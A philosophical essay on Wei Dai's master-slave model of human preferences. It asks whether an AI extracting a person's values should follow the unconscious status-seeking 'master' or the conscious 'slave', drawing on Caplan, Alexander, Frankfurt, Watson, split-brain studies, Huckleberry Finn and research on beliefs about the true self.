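Many economists would have some sympathy for the master, because they are used to trusting whichever part of a person determines what he does. The theory of revealed preference goes back to papers Paul Samuelson published in 1938 and 1948. As Špecián (2019) explains in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, economists who use it treat a person as a black box. They note which options he had and which one he took, then look for a utility function that ranks the options accordingly, without guessing what went on in his mind.

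Špecián illustrates the difficulty with a dinner party described by the economist Richard Thaler. The guests eat half a bowl of cashews in five minutes, the host hides the rest to save their appetites, and everyone is happy. On the revealed-preference view, the guests can't be better off, because they showed they preferred eating the nuts and the host took away that option. If they had kept eating while saying they wanted to stop, on this view they would only have revealed a preference for eating cashews while complaining.

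The economist Caplan (2007) offered a reason to discount the complaints. He argued that much, perhaps most, talk about self-control problems comes from social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people will approve of. His example is a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks, and who sincerely prefers drink to his family. Since the man can keep drinking whatever he says, he says he was a fool, which gets him some pity, because admitting that he likes whiskey better than his wife and children would get him horrified looks.

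Caplan proposed checking this against the success of stickK, a new company that was about to let people sign contracts with themselves, under which they would forfeit money if they failed to lose weight, for example. He predicted that it would remain a niche business, because most people who say they want to change don't. On Econlib (2014), he reported that stickK claimed about $17 million at stake and 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, which he thought impressive for a start-up but a failure by national standards. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020), he wrote that stickK would be a technology giant if people really contained several selves in conflict.

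This is weaker evidence than it looks. Toussaert, who studies self-control, notes that the most popular models imply that people who overvalue the present may want to restrict their own future choices, not that most of them will pay to do so. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that the contracts add a penalty but no help, so a dieter who doubts he will succeed has good reason not to sign. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large company whose members step on a scale in front of one another. Alexander, in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, asked why the balance of power in the mind should be any different when someone decides whether to use stickK. If the unconscious wins when a man decides whether to drink, it can presumably also keep him from signing a contract against drinking.

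Caplan's other test is to imagine a gun to the drinker's head. If the threat would make him stop, he could have stopped all along and preferred not to. Alexander (2020) replied in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* that shingles once made him itch terribly, but he would not have scratched with a gun to his head. By Caplan's test, the disease had merely given him a new preference for scratching.

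Alexander prefers to think of the brain as comparing the strengths of competing pulls and acting on the strongest. He took this picture from research on lampreys and doesn't claim it is literally true of people. In his example, a man's wish to stay sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug lowers the urge to 180. His wish rises to 190 with the help of Alcoholics Anonymous, a therapist, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 deposit he will lose if he drinks, and a book about self-control, so he stops. Then a friend dies and he gives up the meetings. The urge is now 200 and the wish 170, so he drinks again. If the stronger pull is by definition his real preference, his real preference has reversed twice, although he would have endorsed sobriety throughout. Going by whichever pull is stronger at the time therefore fails the test of timing, which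 is the test that made the master attractive.

It also identifies the wrong part of Dai's agent. The slave chooses every action, so someone who watched the mathematician for a month would conclude that he prefers proving theorems to holding office. To find the master in his behaviour, an observer would have to watch him for decades, see him drop each interest when it stopped bringing him status, and count those changes as the agent's choices. Hanson recommends looking for hidden motives in large patterns like this. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he points out that an excuse works only because it is sometimes true. One child's dog may well have eaten the homework, but a teacher could learn a lot by checking whether children with more dogs lose more homework. Even a lifetime of evidence would fit several accounts of what the mathematician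 wanted, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

### The Cynic and the Naive

Alexander also used Caplan's drinker as an example in 2009, when he argued that the two camps agree on the facts and differ only over which part of the mind to call real. He calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory of akrasia and the ordinary view the Naive Theory. On the Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop drinking, but something in his unconscious hijacks his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts and makes him believe otherwise. The theories imply different cures. A friend who accepted the Naive Theory would help the man drink less, while one who accepted the Cynic's Theory would help him stop pretending that he wanted to drink less.

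The two theories agree on the facts only if the Cynic grants that the remorse is sincere. Caplan's drinker might just be lying, but evidence could count against that. Alexander says he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that dieters who are alone usually either resist the cupcakes or feel guilty about eating them. Caplan's position in 2020 is closer to the sincere version, because he thinks heavy drinkers use disease as an excuse so casually that they don't experience it as deception.

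Dai stipulated that the slave is sincere, so no factual question remains about his agent. Caplan may be right that talk of self-control serves a purpose the talker would rather not state, but Dai's toy agent already has that feature, and it doesn't tell us whose preferences to follow. Alexander, who sides with the conscious mind, even objects to the term "revealed preference", because it suggests that a purchase corrects false beliefs about what the buyer wanted.

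Špecián describes a drawback of siding with the conscious mind. The sensible long-term wishes that people report, such as living an industrious and healthy life, may reflect how they want to look more than what they want. An adviser who always sided with those wishes might push people into living out a story they tell to impress others. A defender of the master can fairly say that the slave's sincerity doesn't remove this worry, since the master may have chosen the slave's wishes to make an impression.

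### Is the slave a subroutine?

The subroutine argument depends on whether the slave really is a subroutine, not on whether people lie about drinking, so none of this affects it.

We can ignore the chess program's capturing routine because it has no grasp of the game as a whole, and because the program can overrule it whenever a capture would lose. But the slave has its own picture of the world, can find new ways to reach its goals, and chooses everything the agent does. The master can change what the slave wants but can't overrule it when it acts. If the surgery comes too late, the man will settle into obscure mathematics, which is worth nothing to the master.

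Economists have built models with a similar structure. In *Evolution of Self Control* (Jimenez Gomez, 2023), a Principal that aims at evolutionary fitness sets the utility function of System 2, the deliberate part of the mind. An unconstrained Principal could give System 2 an unbiased utility function, and the two would have no conflict of interest. But Jimenez Gomez assumes that the Principal can't include every relevant variable in that function. System 2 then has more information than the Principal about the details of the social norms around it.

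Dai's master seems to need the slave for much the same reason. It wants status, but the slave has to work out which theorems will impress which professors, and then prove them. This makes the slave more like an employee than a routine. A company may pay for a chemist's research only because it hopes for patents, but that doesn't mean the chemist does the work to get the company patents.

The difference is clearest when the master's purpose fails. Someone who wants money only for what it buys will lose interest in it on an island with no shops, which is what makes money an instrumental value for her. If the mathematician learned that nobody would ever admire another theorem, he would still love mathematics. If the master died overnight, he would go on loving it, probably for the rest of his life, since nothing would be left to remove that love. So mathematics is instrumental for the master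 and terminal for the slave. Anyone who calls it instrumental for "the agent as a whole" has already adopted the master's point of view.

Persistence alone doesn't make a goal count. A thermostat will keep heating a house after everyone has moved out. But it won't switch to another source of heat when the boiler breaks, whereas the mathematician would look for another way to do mathematics if his university closed.

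The master's power to delete the slave's goals doesn't give it a better claim to have its preferences extracted, because being able to destroy something doesn't make it yours. If a brain surgeon could remove your love for your children, you would have reason to fear him, but the love would still be yours.

### Where a goal came from

A defender of the master could concede all this but argue that the slave's preferences come from the master's. The slave loves mathematics only because the master wanted status, so perhaps the real purpose of that love is to gain status.

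The trouble is that the master's goals have origins too. On the usual evolutionary account, people care about status because it helped their ancestors leave descendants. If a goal is merely instrumental whenever it exists to serve some further purpose, then the master's desire for status is as instrumental as the slave's love of mathematics. The procedure should return neither office nor theorems, but as many children as possible. (One of Dai's readers offered Isaac Newton as proof that mathematics can bring status. Another replied that Newton never reproduced.)

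The defender needs a rule that traces goals back from the slave to the master and then stops, and an appeal to origins gives no reason to stop there rather than continue to natural selection. An obvious answer is that the master is part of the agent and natural selection isn't. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his posts, writing that cognitive causes are made of neurons and evolutionary causes are made of ancestors. But the slave's love of mathematics is in the head too, so being in the head doesn't favor the master.

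For a more familiar case, suppose parents make their daughter learn the cello to help her get into a good university. She gets in and they lose interest in the cello, but at forty she still plays quartets every Sunday. A list of what she cares about would include playing the cello, not getting into university.

A strange origin sometimes makes us suspicious of a desire. In his 2020 reply, Alexander imagines a machine that beams into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan can't in practice resist it, and he loses his job and his friends. He would surely want to find and destroy the machine, and we should support him. But the urge is alien because he doesn't enjoy slapping himself or think it reasonable, not merely because something outside him caused it. He would be just as right to want rid of it if his own genes were the cause. Alexander calls unendorsed desires like this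 one "urges" and desires that people want to have "goals". By that definition, the mathematician's love of theorems is a goal, even though the master put it there.

Dai's master might be able to make the man approve of slapping himself, which would be worse than what Alexander's machine does. The master would then have installed the man's approval too, and it is hard to see how that approval could show that the desire was the man's own. This weakens the slave's claim to its goals without strengthening the master's.

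In the conversation with Callard, Hanson distinguishes two kinds of motive that people confuse here. Distal motives are the evolutionary pressures that shaped a behaviour, and proximate motives are what is in your head when you act. Callard brought up sexual desire, which may have evolved because it leads to children, though many people want sex and don't want children. She said she learned nothing from the evolutionary explanation about what she was after. Hanson replied that it explains many details, such as whom people find attractive, and that thinking about it can change a desire to some extent.

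The master's desire for status doesn't fit neatly as either a proximate or a distal motive. It is in the man's head, as a proximate motive would be, but he can't find it there. The usual evidence for hidden motives doesn't distinguish a master from a distal motive. If people tend to drop hobbies that bring them no status, some part of them may be pursuing status, or evolution may simply have given them interests that fade without recognition. In the second case, the master is dead, as Yudkowsky held, and has no preferences to extract.

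Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, wanted people to distinguish sharply between evolutionary and cognitive reasons for behaviour. One reader replied that when he tried to say why he wanted something, he sometimes found himself thinking about status and what others would think of him. Status was evidently a proximate motive for him, but he could report it, so his case can also be explained without a master.

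Hanson himself moves easily from what we are built to do to what we want. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that much of what people do is showing off, and then added, "we are built to do that. That's the thing we want to do". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Cowen had suggested earlier that a lot of modern behaviour might be an accident of very general traits meeting new surroundings, since nobody evolved to visit the Minneapolis Institute of Art at the age of 74. Hanson thought our evolved responses still work fairly well there, because art is impressive and hard to make. Even if he is right, that explains why people go to museums without showing what they want when they get there.

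### Given high office

If an AI follows the master's preferences anyway and puts the mathematician in high office while he still loves mathematics, he will say that he never wanted it. He likes this future the least of the four, and he will ask to go back to his theorems.

Špecián distinguishes paternalists, who overrule people's choices to serve those people's ends better, from perfectionists, who replace the ends. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a mild paternalism that aims to leave people better off "as judged by themselves". If the master is the man's true self, the AI is a paternalist. If not, it is a perfectionist that has forced somebody else's ends on him, even though those ends come from part of his own mind.

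Callard noticed a similar danger in medicine, where Hanson believes people spend money largely to show one another that they care. Callard suggested that a health official who acted on this might pay for more displays of caring and cut any treatment whose benefits nobody noticed. Hanson added that if people mainly want education to rank them above others, spending more on everybody's education won't give them what they want. An AI that served a whole country of masters, all wanting status and power, would immediately face the same problem, because there are only so many high offices.

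The best reply for a defender of the master is that the slave does all the talking, so we would hear the same complaint whether or not the master's preferences were the agent's own. In another interview, Ideas Having Sex's *Robin Hanson*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary rather than a president or king, and nobody expects a press secretary to know the real reasons for a policy. The comparison fits Dai's agent poorly in one respect, because the slave also makes all the decisions, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the slave's testimony.

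The defender can add that the protest probably won't last. A reluctant politician may resign, so the master will soon give the man a passion for public service. He will then score office at 6 instead of 0 and no longer see the appeal of number theory. If the master had made this change a week earlier, the man might have accepted the office gladly, and it seems odd for so much to depend on a week.

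But the master will operate only if it has something to gain. If the AI guarantees the man his office whatever he says or does, the master already has its 10, and the slave's contentment isn't one of its terminal values. As long as the man stayed healthy, the master would have no reason to change anything, and could leave him in office for thirty years, longing for his theorems.

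## Taking the preferences of the conscious slave

An AI working for the slave would give the mathematician a life of proving theorems that nobody reads, at least while he still loves mathematics. He would be delighted, since he scores that future at 10, though the master scores it at 0.

The master can't speak, so the absence of complaints doesn't show that we are treating it well, and we need some other reason to leave its preferences out. Alexander gave several in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*: "Conscious minds are potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden." Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a toothache hurts. If the slave alone has them, it may be the only part that matters morally. Its ability to reason and make moral judgements supports a different argument, that only the slave can endorse its desires. Some of Dai's readers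 also suggested an argument from authorship, that the slave is the one asking the question and would be the one to build the AI.

These arguments don't always favour the same thing. A newborn baby can suffer but can't endorse anything, and a company's board can write a program without the company feeling anything.

### Only the slave can feel

If only conscious beings matter morally, and the slave is conscious while the master isn't, then we wrong nobody by ignoring the master.

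Alexander defended this view in a discussion with readers. He imagined installing a program on a laptop that detected beautiful women nearby and displayed an instruction to mate with them. He wouldn't feel obliged to obey the laptop, and he saw no reason to give a similar program more respect because it ran in his brain. He felt his lust, which had no feelings of its own. If an unsatisfied desire were itself unhappy, he added, we could ask whether its unhappiness had feelings too. He granted that the unconscious is very capable, but he thought the same of honeybees and didn't credit them with human-level intelligence. One reader replied that the unconscious can read distorted letters that programmers at the time couldn't get a computer to read reliably. Alexander answered that it also handles much of chess and grammar, so its ability to perform complex tasks wasn't in dispute. He doubted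 that it was more than a set of sophisticated, specialized programs.

Dai's master is much cleverer than lust, because it plans a career. But if feeling is what matters, the ability to plan doesn't give the master's preferences any weight, just as it doesn't give weight to a chess program's.

The claim that the master feels nothing is harder to check, because the master in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* might be conscious but mute, as Dai admitted. Split-brain patients make this possibility easier to imagine. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Speech usually depends on the left half, which receives what the patient sees to the right of centre. If an experimenter briefly shows a word on the left, many of these patients say they saw nothing, yet the left hand, which the right half mostly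 controls, can pick out the object the word names.

In 1977, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga described P.S., a teenage patient whose right hemisphere could, unusually, spell. When they asked him aloud what job he would choose, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they showed the crucial word of the question only to his right hemisphere, his left hand arranged letter tiles to spell "automobile race". Anyone who relied on a spoken interview to extract P.S.'s preferences would have missed the second answer.

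His spoken explanations were unreliable too. In another test, his left half saw a chicken claw while his right half saw a snowy scene, and he had to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that was talking explained the shovel without having seen the snow.

Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have two streams of consciousness. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two of them in 2017 and found that they could report, by speaking or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view and where it was, but couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception without dividing consciousness. Even if P.S. did have two minds, the studies wouldn't show that anybody has a conscious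 master, because the right half of a brain isn't the unconscious and most people's brains are intact. They do show why "I'm the only one in here" is weak evidence when it comes from the part that does all the talking, since the man in Dai's model would say it whether or not his master was conscious.

On these numbers, a small chance that the master is conscious doesn't change the slave's answer, although it might with others. Suppose that a master's point counts as much as a slave's if the master matters morally, and counts for nothing if it doesn't. This assumption isn't in the table, but it lets us do the sum. If p is the probability that the master matters, obscure mathematics is worth 10 and the professorship is worth 7 + 6p, so the professorship comes out ahead once p is above one half. High office is worth 10p, which is always less than 7 + 6p because p is at most 1. If a master's point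 counted for only half as much as a slave's, the professorship would only draw level with mathematics even if the master certainly mattered.

We might also question whether consciousness is necessary. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer gave a well-known defence of the view that having interests requires the capacity for suffering and enjoyment, and therefore consciousness. Kicking a stone along the road doesn't harm its interests, because nothing we do to a stone could affect its welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer.

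On a rival theory of welfare, your life goes better when you get what you want, whether or not you feel the difference. A woman who wants a faithful husband is worse off if he cheats on her, even if she never finds out. If a frustrated desire can harm her without affecting her experience, it isn't obvious why a being must have experiences to be harmed in this way. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that some AI agents may have welfare because they have beliefs and desires, and that welfare doesn't require consciousness. If they are right, Dai's master has a strong claim to count, since Dai gave it terminal values and enough intelligence to pursue them.

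A defender of Singer's view can reply that the deceived wife can care about her marriage, even if she never feels this particular harm. If an agent had no capacity to feel at all, it would be hard to say who is worse off when its desire goes unmet. I find it hard to judge which side is right, but the master's moral status depends on the answer, and more detail about the toy agent would not settle it.

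Other readers thought Alexander was wrong to identify with his conscious part because it was so small. One estimated that at least 90 per cent of the mind is unconscious. Another reader replied that a large vehicle weighs far more than its driver's brain, yet the driver isn't wrong to identify with the brain instead of the steel. The reply seems right to me, because if what matters is the capacity to feel, the amount of unfeeling machinery is irrelevant.

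A reader raised a better objection, doubting that the conscious mind is a definite part of the mind. Annoyance with a friend may be conscious while you are thinking about what he did and unconscious an hour later when you are thinking about how much you like him, though it hasn't moved to a different part of the brain. Dai could specify which part of his agent was conscious because he invented the agent. In a person, a procedure that counted only conscious preferences might include a desire at one moment and exclude the same desire an hour later.

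The consciousness argument also doesn't show that we should give the slave what it prefers. If the slave can suffer and the master can't, we have reason to care how the slave's life goes, but its life might go better if we didn't follow its preferences. The mathematician, for example, might be lonely with his unread theorems and much happier as a professor, even though he prefers obscurity by 10 to 7. Someone who cares about him only because he can feel might choose the professorship for him. To defend following his actual ranking, we need some reason to think it has authority.

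### Standing behind a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the most influential account of that authority. In this account, people have first-order desires to do things, such as take a drug or finish some work, and second-order desires to have or not have certain desires. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

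A second-order desire needn't be a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to act on that desire, and he may make sure he can't get the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can reasonably say that the force moving him isn't his own, although the craving is literally his. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. He might plan cleverly to get his next dose, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the craving. The willing addict is pleased with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded.

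This gives the slave a good claim to its love of mathematics. The man is glad to be a mathematician and wants that love to go on directing his work. On Frankfurt's account, it doesn't matter much that some other agency caused the love. He considers a willing addict whom somebody else deliberately made an addict, and thinks both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

The account is less clear about the master's goals. Frankfurt allows that people can want things without knowing it, and even while believing that they don't, so the mathematician may want status after all. He has neither identified with that desire nor rejected it, because he has never noticed it. This makes him closer to the wanton than to the unwilling addict, who has rejected his craving. Excluding the master's goals because the mathematician would reject them requires a guess about what he would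 think if he knew about them.

Frankfurt's hierarchy can also be read as favouring the master, though it was supposed to favour the slave. When the master performs surgery, it chooses which desire will move the man to act. If we treat the whole agent as one person, this looks like a second-order volition, a desire about which desire to act on. A defender of the slave would reply that the master's desire is about somebody else's desires, like a father's wish that his son love football. But that reply assumes that the master and the slave are separate individuals, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

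Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised the more general question of why a desire should have any special authority merely because it is about another desire. The wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins, and someone could be just as indifferent about his second-order desires. Adding a third level would only raise the question again. Watson wrote that putting second-order volitions into a conflict just increases "the number of contenders".

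Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with a desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no question remains about whether he wants to want to want to concentrate. Watson thought this was either a lame reply or an admission that orders of desire weren't the important thing. If decisive commitment can end the regress, people could simply commit themselves to a course of action without first forming a higher-order desire.

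Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath doesn't value the child's death even slightly, so she has nothing to weigh against her reasons for not doing it. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex is worthwhile but that celibacy suits him better, so he gives up something he values. The other thinks his sexual feelings are the devil's work, so in his own view he loses nothing by abstaining.

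On Watson's view, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. These values make up his valuational system, which combines with his factual beliefs to produce judgements about what he should do, all things considered. His motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. A free agent's actions flow from his values, while an unfree agent's own motives prevent this. People usually ask first what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to win. They want a desire to prevail because they have judged the action it favours to be worth doing.

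Watson's account suits the slave better than Frankfurt's does. The slave can explain why mathematics is worth devoting a life to. The master ranks outcomes, but Dai never suggests that it thinks status is good. On Watson's terms, the master seems to have powerful desires but no values, however cleverly it pursues those desires.

But Watson only moves the regress from desires to values, as Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. If I sincerely put some strange pursuit at the centre of my idea of a good life, you may be willing to let me get on with it, but you can still doubt that it is rational. Unless we have reason to believe that we evaluate ourselves correctly, calling something a value doesn't give it authority over a desire.

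Watson's partial answer is that nobody can step outside all of his values at once. A man can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others that he keeps, so the questioning stops when he has no remaining value from which to object. This is a sensible place for an extraction procedure to stop, since going further would mean using values that the man doesn't hold. It doesn't show that his values are good. It also may not work for a badly divided person, since someone torn deeply enough between two standpoints may, as Watson suspected, have no standpoint at all.

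### The part that writes the program

A reader of Dai's post argued that we don't need to settle these questions. Since we are the slave and we are designing the AI, he said, whatever we choose to do already counts as extracting our preferences.

This is true in a way, but it doesn't help the mathematician decide what to write. Suppose he feels sorry for the master and programs the AI to give the master half of what it wants. He would still be acting on the slave's preferences. Another reader made a similar point, saying that if he were the slave, he would count the master's preferences exactly as much as the slave cared about the master's goals. The decision is the mathematician's because he writes the program, but he is still asking which decision to make.

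It also does not apply to an outsider. Yudkowsky found it easier to imagine Dai's agents as aliens he had met and wanted to help. He asked whether the slave might help him if it had the upper hand, while the master would use him or take him apart. That would give an outsider a practical reason to favour the slave. Dai replied that the answer depended on what values the master had given the slave at the time. The master might also help a stranger if this brought it status, and an altruistic slave might take the stranger apart for a cause the master didn't care about.

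Dai's version of the argument was partly about power, since the slave could run its own AI before the master had time to act. Dai asked Hanson whether a slave in this position had any ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences. Hanson found the takeover hard to imagine without a complete redesign of the human mind, because neither part can function without the other. Even if it could happen, being able to lock the master out wouldn't give the slave a better claim, just as being able to delete the slave's goals doesn't give the master one.

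The conscious mind is the author here, and its opinion of its own importance is also easy to predict. Minsky's *The Self* (2005) describes an imaginary woman, Joan, whose mind contains many sub-personalities, including a business self that prefers whatever is profitable, an ethical self that prefers her ideals, and a social self that prefers to please her friends. Minsky observed that whichever sub-personality is in control may claim that its goals are those of the "genuine" Joan. We would expect any of them to claim this, so the claim is very weak evidence that it is true. Alexander (2011) admitted to something similar, writing that his thoughts and the words he was typing were allied with the conscious faction of his mind and intended to respect that alliance by arguing that the conscious mind was best.

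I think the authorship argument is still right about one thing. To persuade the mathematician to give the master a share, you have to appeal to something he cares about, such as fairness or his own comfort, because nothing else would give him a reason to act. For instance, the master can make him feel pain, and he might get some relief by taking the professorship. But such appeals could still convince him to give the master a great deal.

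### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he has grown up believing that Jim is another person's property, and he thinks he is helping to rob a woman who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask about his companion, he finds that he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

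Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy wins. Huck has no argument against slavery and doesn't think of his feeling for Jim as a moral reason. His considered judgement, the one he would state if asked, is that he ought to give Jim up. A machine that extracted that judgement and acted on it to help Huck would send Jim back to slavery.

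Even if Huck's judgement that he should return Jim came from his upbringing, Watson's distinction doesn't show that it wasn't his own. Watson says that upbringing can leave people with attitudes they don't value, such as a lingering horror of divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married. But Huck does see a justification for returning Jim, since he accepts the rules about property and has no others to set against them.

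Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, but not that they should always follow them, since sympathy can make a parent refuse a child a painful injection. He compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who recognised that mass murder strained ordinary human feeling and praised his men for overcoming it. Nomy Arpaly defends Huck more strongly. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that he acts on more than a soft-hearted impulse, because during his time on the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to that fact although he can't put it into words. If she is right, the desire Huck disowns is more responsive to moral reasons than the judgement he endorses.

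This is a serious problem for the endorsement argument but a much smaller one for the other arguments for the slave. Huck's sympathy is as conscious as his guilt, and it determines what he says to the men with guns. If the slave is everything conscious in a mind, both sides of Huck's conflict belong to the slave. The story doesn't support the case for the master in Dai's model either, since saving Jim serves none of the master's goals. It is a reason to consider all of a person's conscious responses, including those he would be ashamed to defend.

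A defender of endorsement could say that Huck would side with his sympathy if he thought for longer, and that may be true. But people can also reason themselves out of their sympathies, so a procedure that returned whatever Huck would eventually endorse would need to specify which kind of thinking to simulate.

One of Alexander's commenters raised a similar doubt about principles in general. He argued that we notice our reactions to particular cases and then make up a principle that seems to fit them, but sooner or later a philosopher finds a case that the principle gets wrong. His example was the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit derived from the principle that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. On that principle, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Most people recoil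 from this, and many then revise the principle. The commenter inferred that the unconscious knows our ethics better than the conscious mind does, and that conscious ethics consists of guesses about what the unconscious will accept.

He exaggerated a little, as he half admitted. People sometimes keep the principle and decide the reaction was a mistake. Also, a process that supplies reactions needn't be a second party with its own preferences. English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong long before they can state the rule it breaks, but nobody thinks their unconscious grammar has wishes we ought to satisfy.

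The example does show that it would be careless to serve the slave by just asking for his principles and acting on them. Imagine someone who believes in maximizing total welfare and hasn't yet heard of the Repugnant Conclusion. A machine that acted on his principle might fill the world with people whose lives were barely worth living, and he would be consciously horrified. A better procedure would also show him particular outcomes and treat his reactions as evidence about what he valued.

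### Whom people call the true self

Many people naturally see the reflective part of a person as the real one. When an addict struggles to stay clean, they take the wish to stay clean as his own and the craving as something that has happened to him. Psychologists have tested this intuition, which would give some support to extracting the conscious slave's preferences if it is widespread and reliable.

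In the first experiment of Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 participants read about a person who was different from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed. Some read about morally good changes, some about bad ones and some about neutral ones. They judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self or only a surface self, and more often saw the true self in changes for the better. A second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently, and people tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics.

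Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans after publishing their plan. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the tested difference accounts for, after excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors.

| Effect on true-self judgements | Original | Replication |
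|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choosing between true and surface self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good or bad change, rated on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fit with the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The effect of moral goodness shrank but remained large. The political effect was much bigger than in the original. Lee and Feldman had let people call themselves independent or "other" instead of making everyone choose between liberal and conservative. They expected this to reduce noise, but I doubt it alone explains such a large increase.

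To test whether these results reflect American optimism, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, gave each of 280 Americans a questionnaire measuring misanthropy and six stories, either all about changes for the better or all about changes for the worse. In one, a man called Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Some participants predicted whether he would go back to his old ways. Others rated, from 1 to 9, how far he was now being true to "the deepest, most essential aspects of his being". As expected, misanthropy was related to people's predictions, but even the misanthropes tended to see the true self in good behaviour. In a further study, the researchers compared the United States with Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to think of the self as more connected to others, and found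 an effect of similar size in every country.

None of this shows that people identify the true self with the reflective part. Most observers also approve of the addict's reflective desire, so we can't tell whether they are responding to its being reflective or to its being good. De Freitas and colleagues describe a case from earlier work that separates these features. A man believes that homosexuality is wrong but desires other men. His belief is the reflective part, and on Frankfurt's account he has sided with it against the desire. If people identified the true self with the reflective part, they should all pick the belief. Conservatives were more likely to do so, but liberals were more likely to say that the desire came from his true self.

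The same bias may affect the words philosophers use to state the endorsement argument. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that observers' moral views also influence whether they think a person values something or has shown weakness of will. Watson meant valuing to be a fact about the person's own outlook, but two observers who knew the same facts about a man might disagree about what he values because they disagree about what is good.

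The bias also extends to things other than minds. People told about a country with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others tended to say that the good laws reflected its true essence. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that people generally assume things have hidden essences and that those essences are good. Since people apply the same habit to countries, we are unlikely to learn from it which part of a brain deserves our loyalty.

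We should therefore be careful with our reactions to both Huck and the mathematician. Most modern readers, who hate slavery, think the real Huck is the boy who lies for Jim. The mathematician's admirers may feel that he has finally found himself when he turns to philanthropy, but they will say that power corrupted him when he gains office and loses interest in the poor. An engineer with the same feelings could sincerely build an AI to serve the man's "true self" without noticing that he had chosen the preferences he wanted the man to have.

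## What to do when the conscious part's values keep changing

The mathematician loves theorems this week and will love philanthropy in two weeks. He is conscious and endorses his preferences at both times, so the reasons for siding with the slave support both sets of preferences equally well. On the scores in the table, a machine would choose obscure mathematics if it ran before the surgery and anonymous giving if it ran afterwards. Dai objected to this accident of timing in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*.

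One of Dai's readers didn't see why the randomness mattered. People often want something for its own sake even though chance strongly influenced what they want, and they usually still want it after thinking about this. He thought romantic relationships were the clearest case. A woman who met her husband because she missed a train knows that she would probably have married somebody else if she had caught it, but she doesn't conclude that she has no real preference for him.

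This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a chance origin discredits a desire, but Dai was worried about a different accident, the timing of the extraction. The missed train influenced whom the woman came to love, but she will now name the same man whenever we ask her. The mathematician is more like a woman who falls sincerely in love with someone new every few years, and who then meets a machine that will permanently marry her to whomever she loves that day. Nothing is wrong with her love for that person, but the machine's timing determines whom she is married to for the next forty years.

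The same reader suggested that trade might remove the randomness. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches, so the machine might reach the mathematician in some branches and the philanthropist in others. If both reasoned the same way, they could in effect agree on a policy for all the branches. But both would have to prefer that policy to having no deal. Suppose each slave meets the machine in half the branches and cares about what happens in all of them. Without a deal, half the branches contain obscure mathematics and half contain anonymous giving, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 to the mathematician and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the philanthropist. A professorship in every branch would be worth 7 to the mathematician but only 2 to the philanthropist, who would refuse it. No other mixture of the four futures is better for both than having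 no deal.

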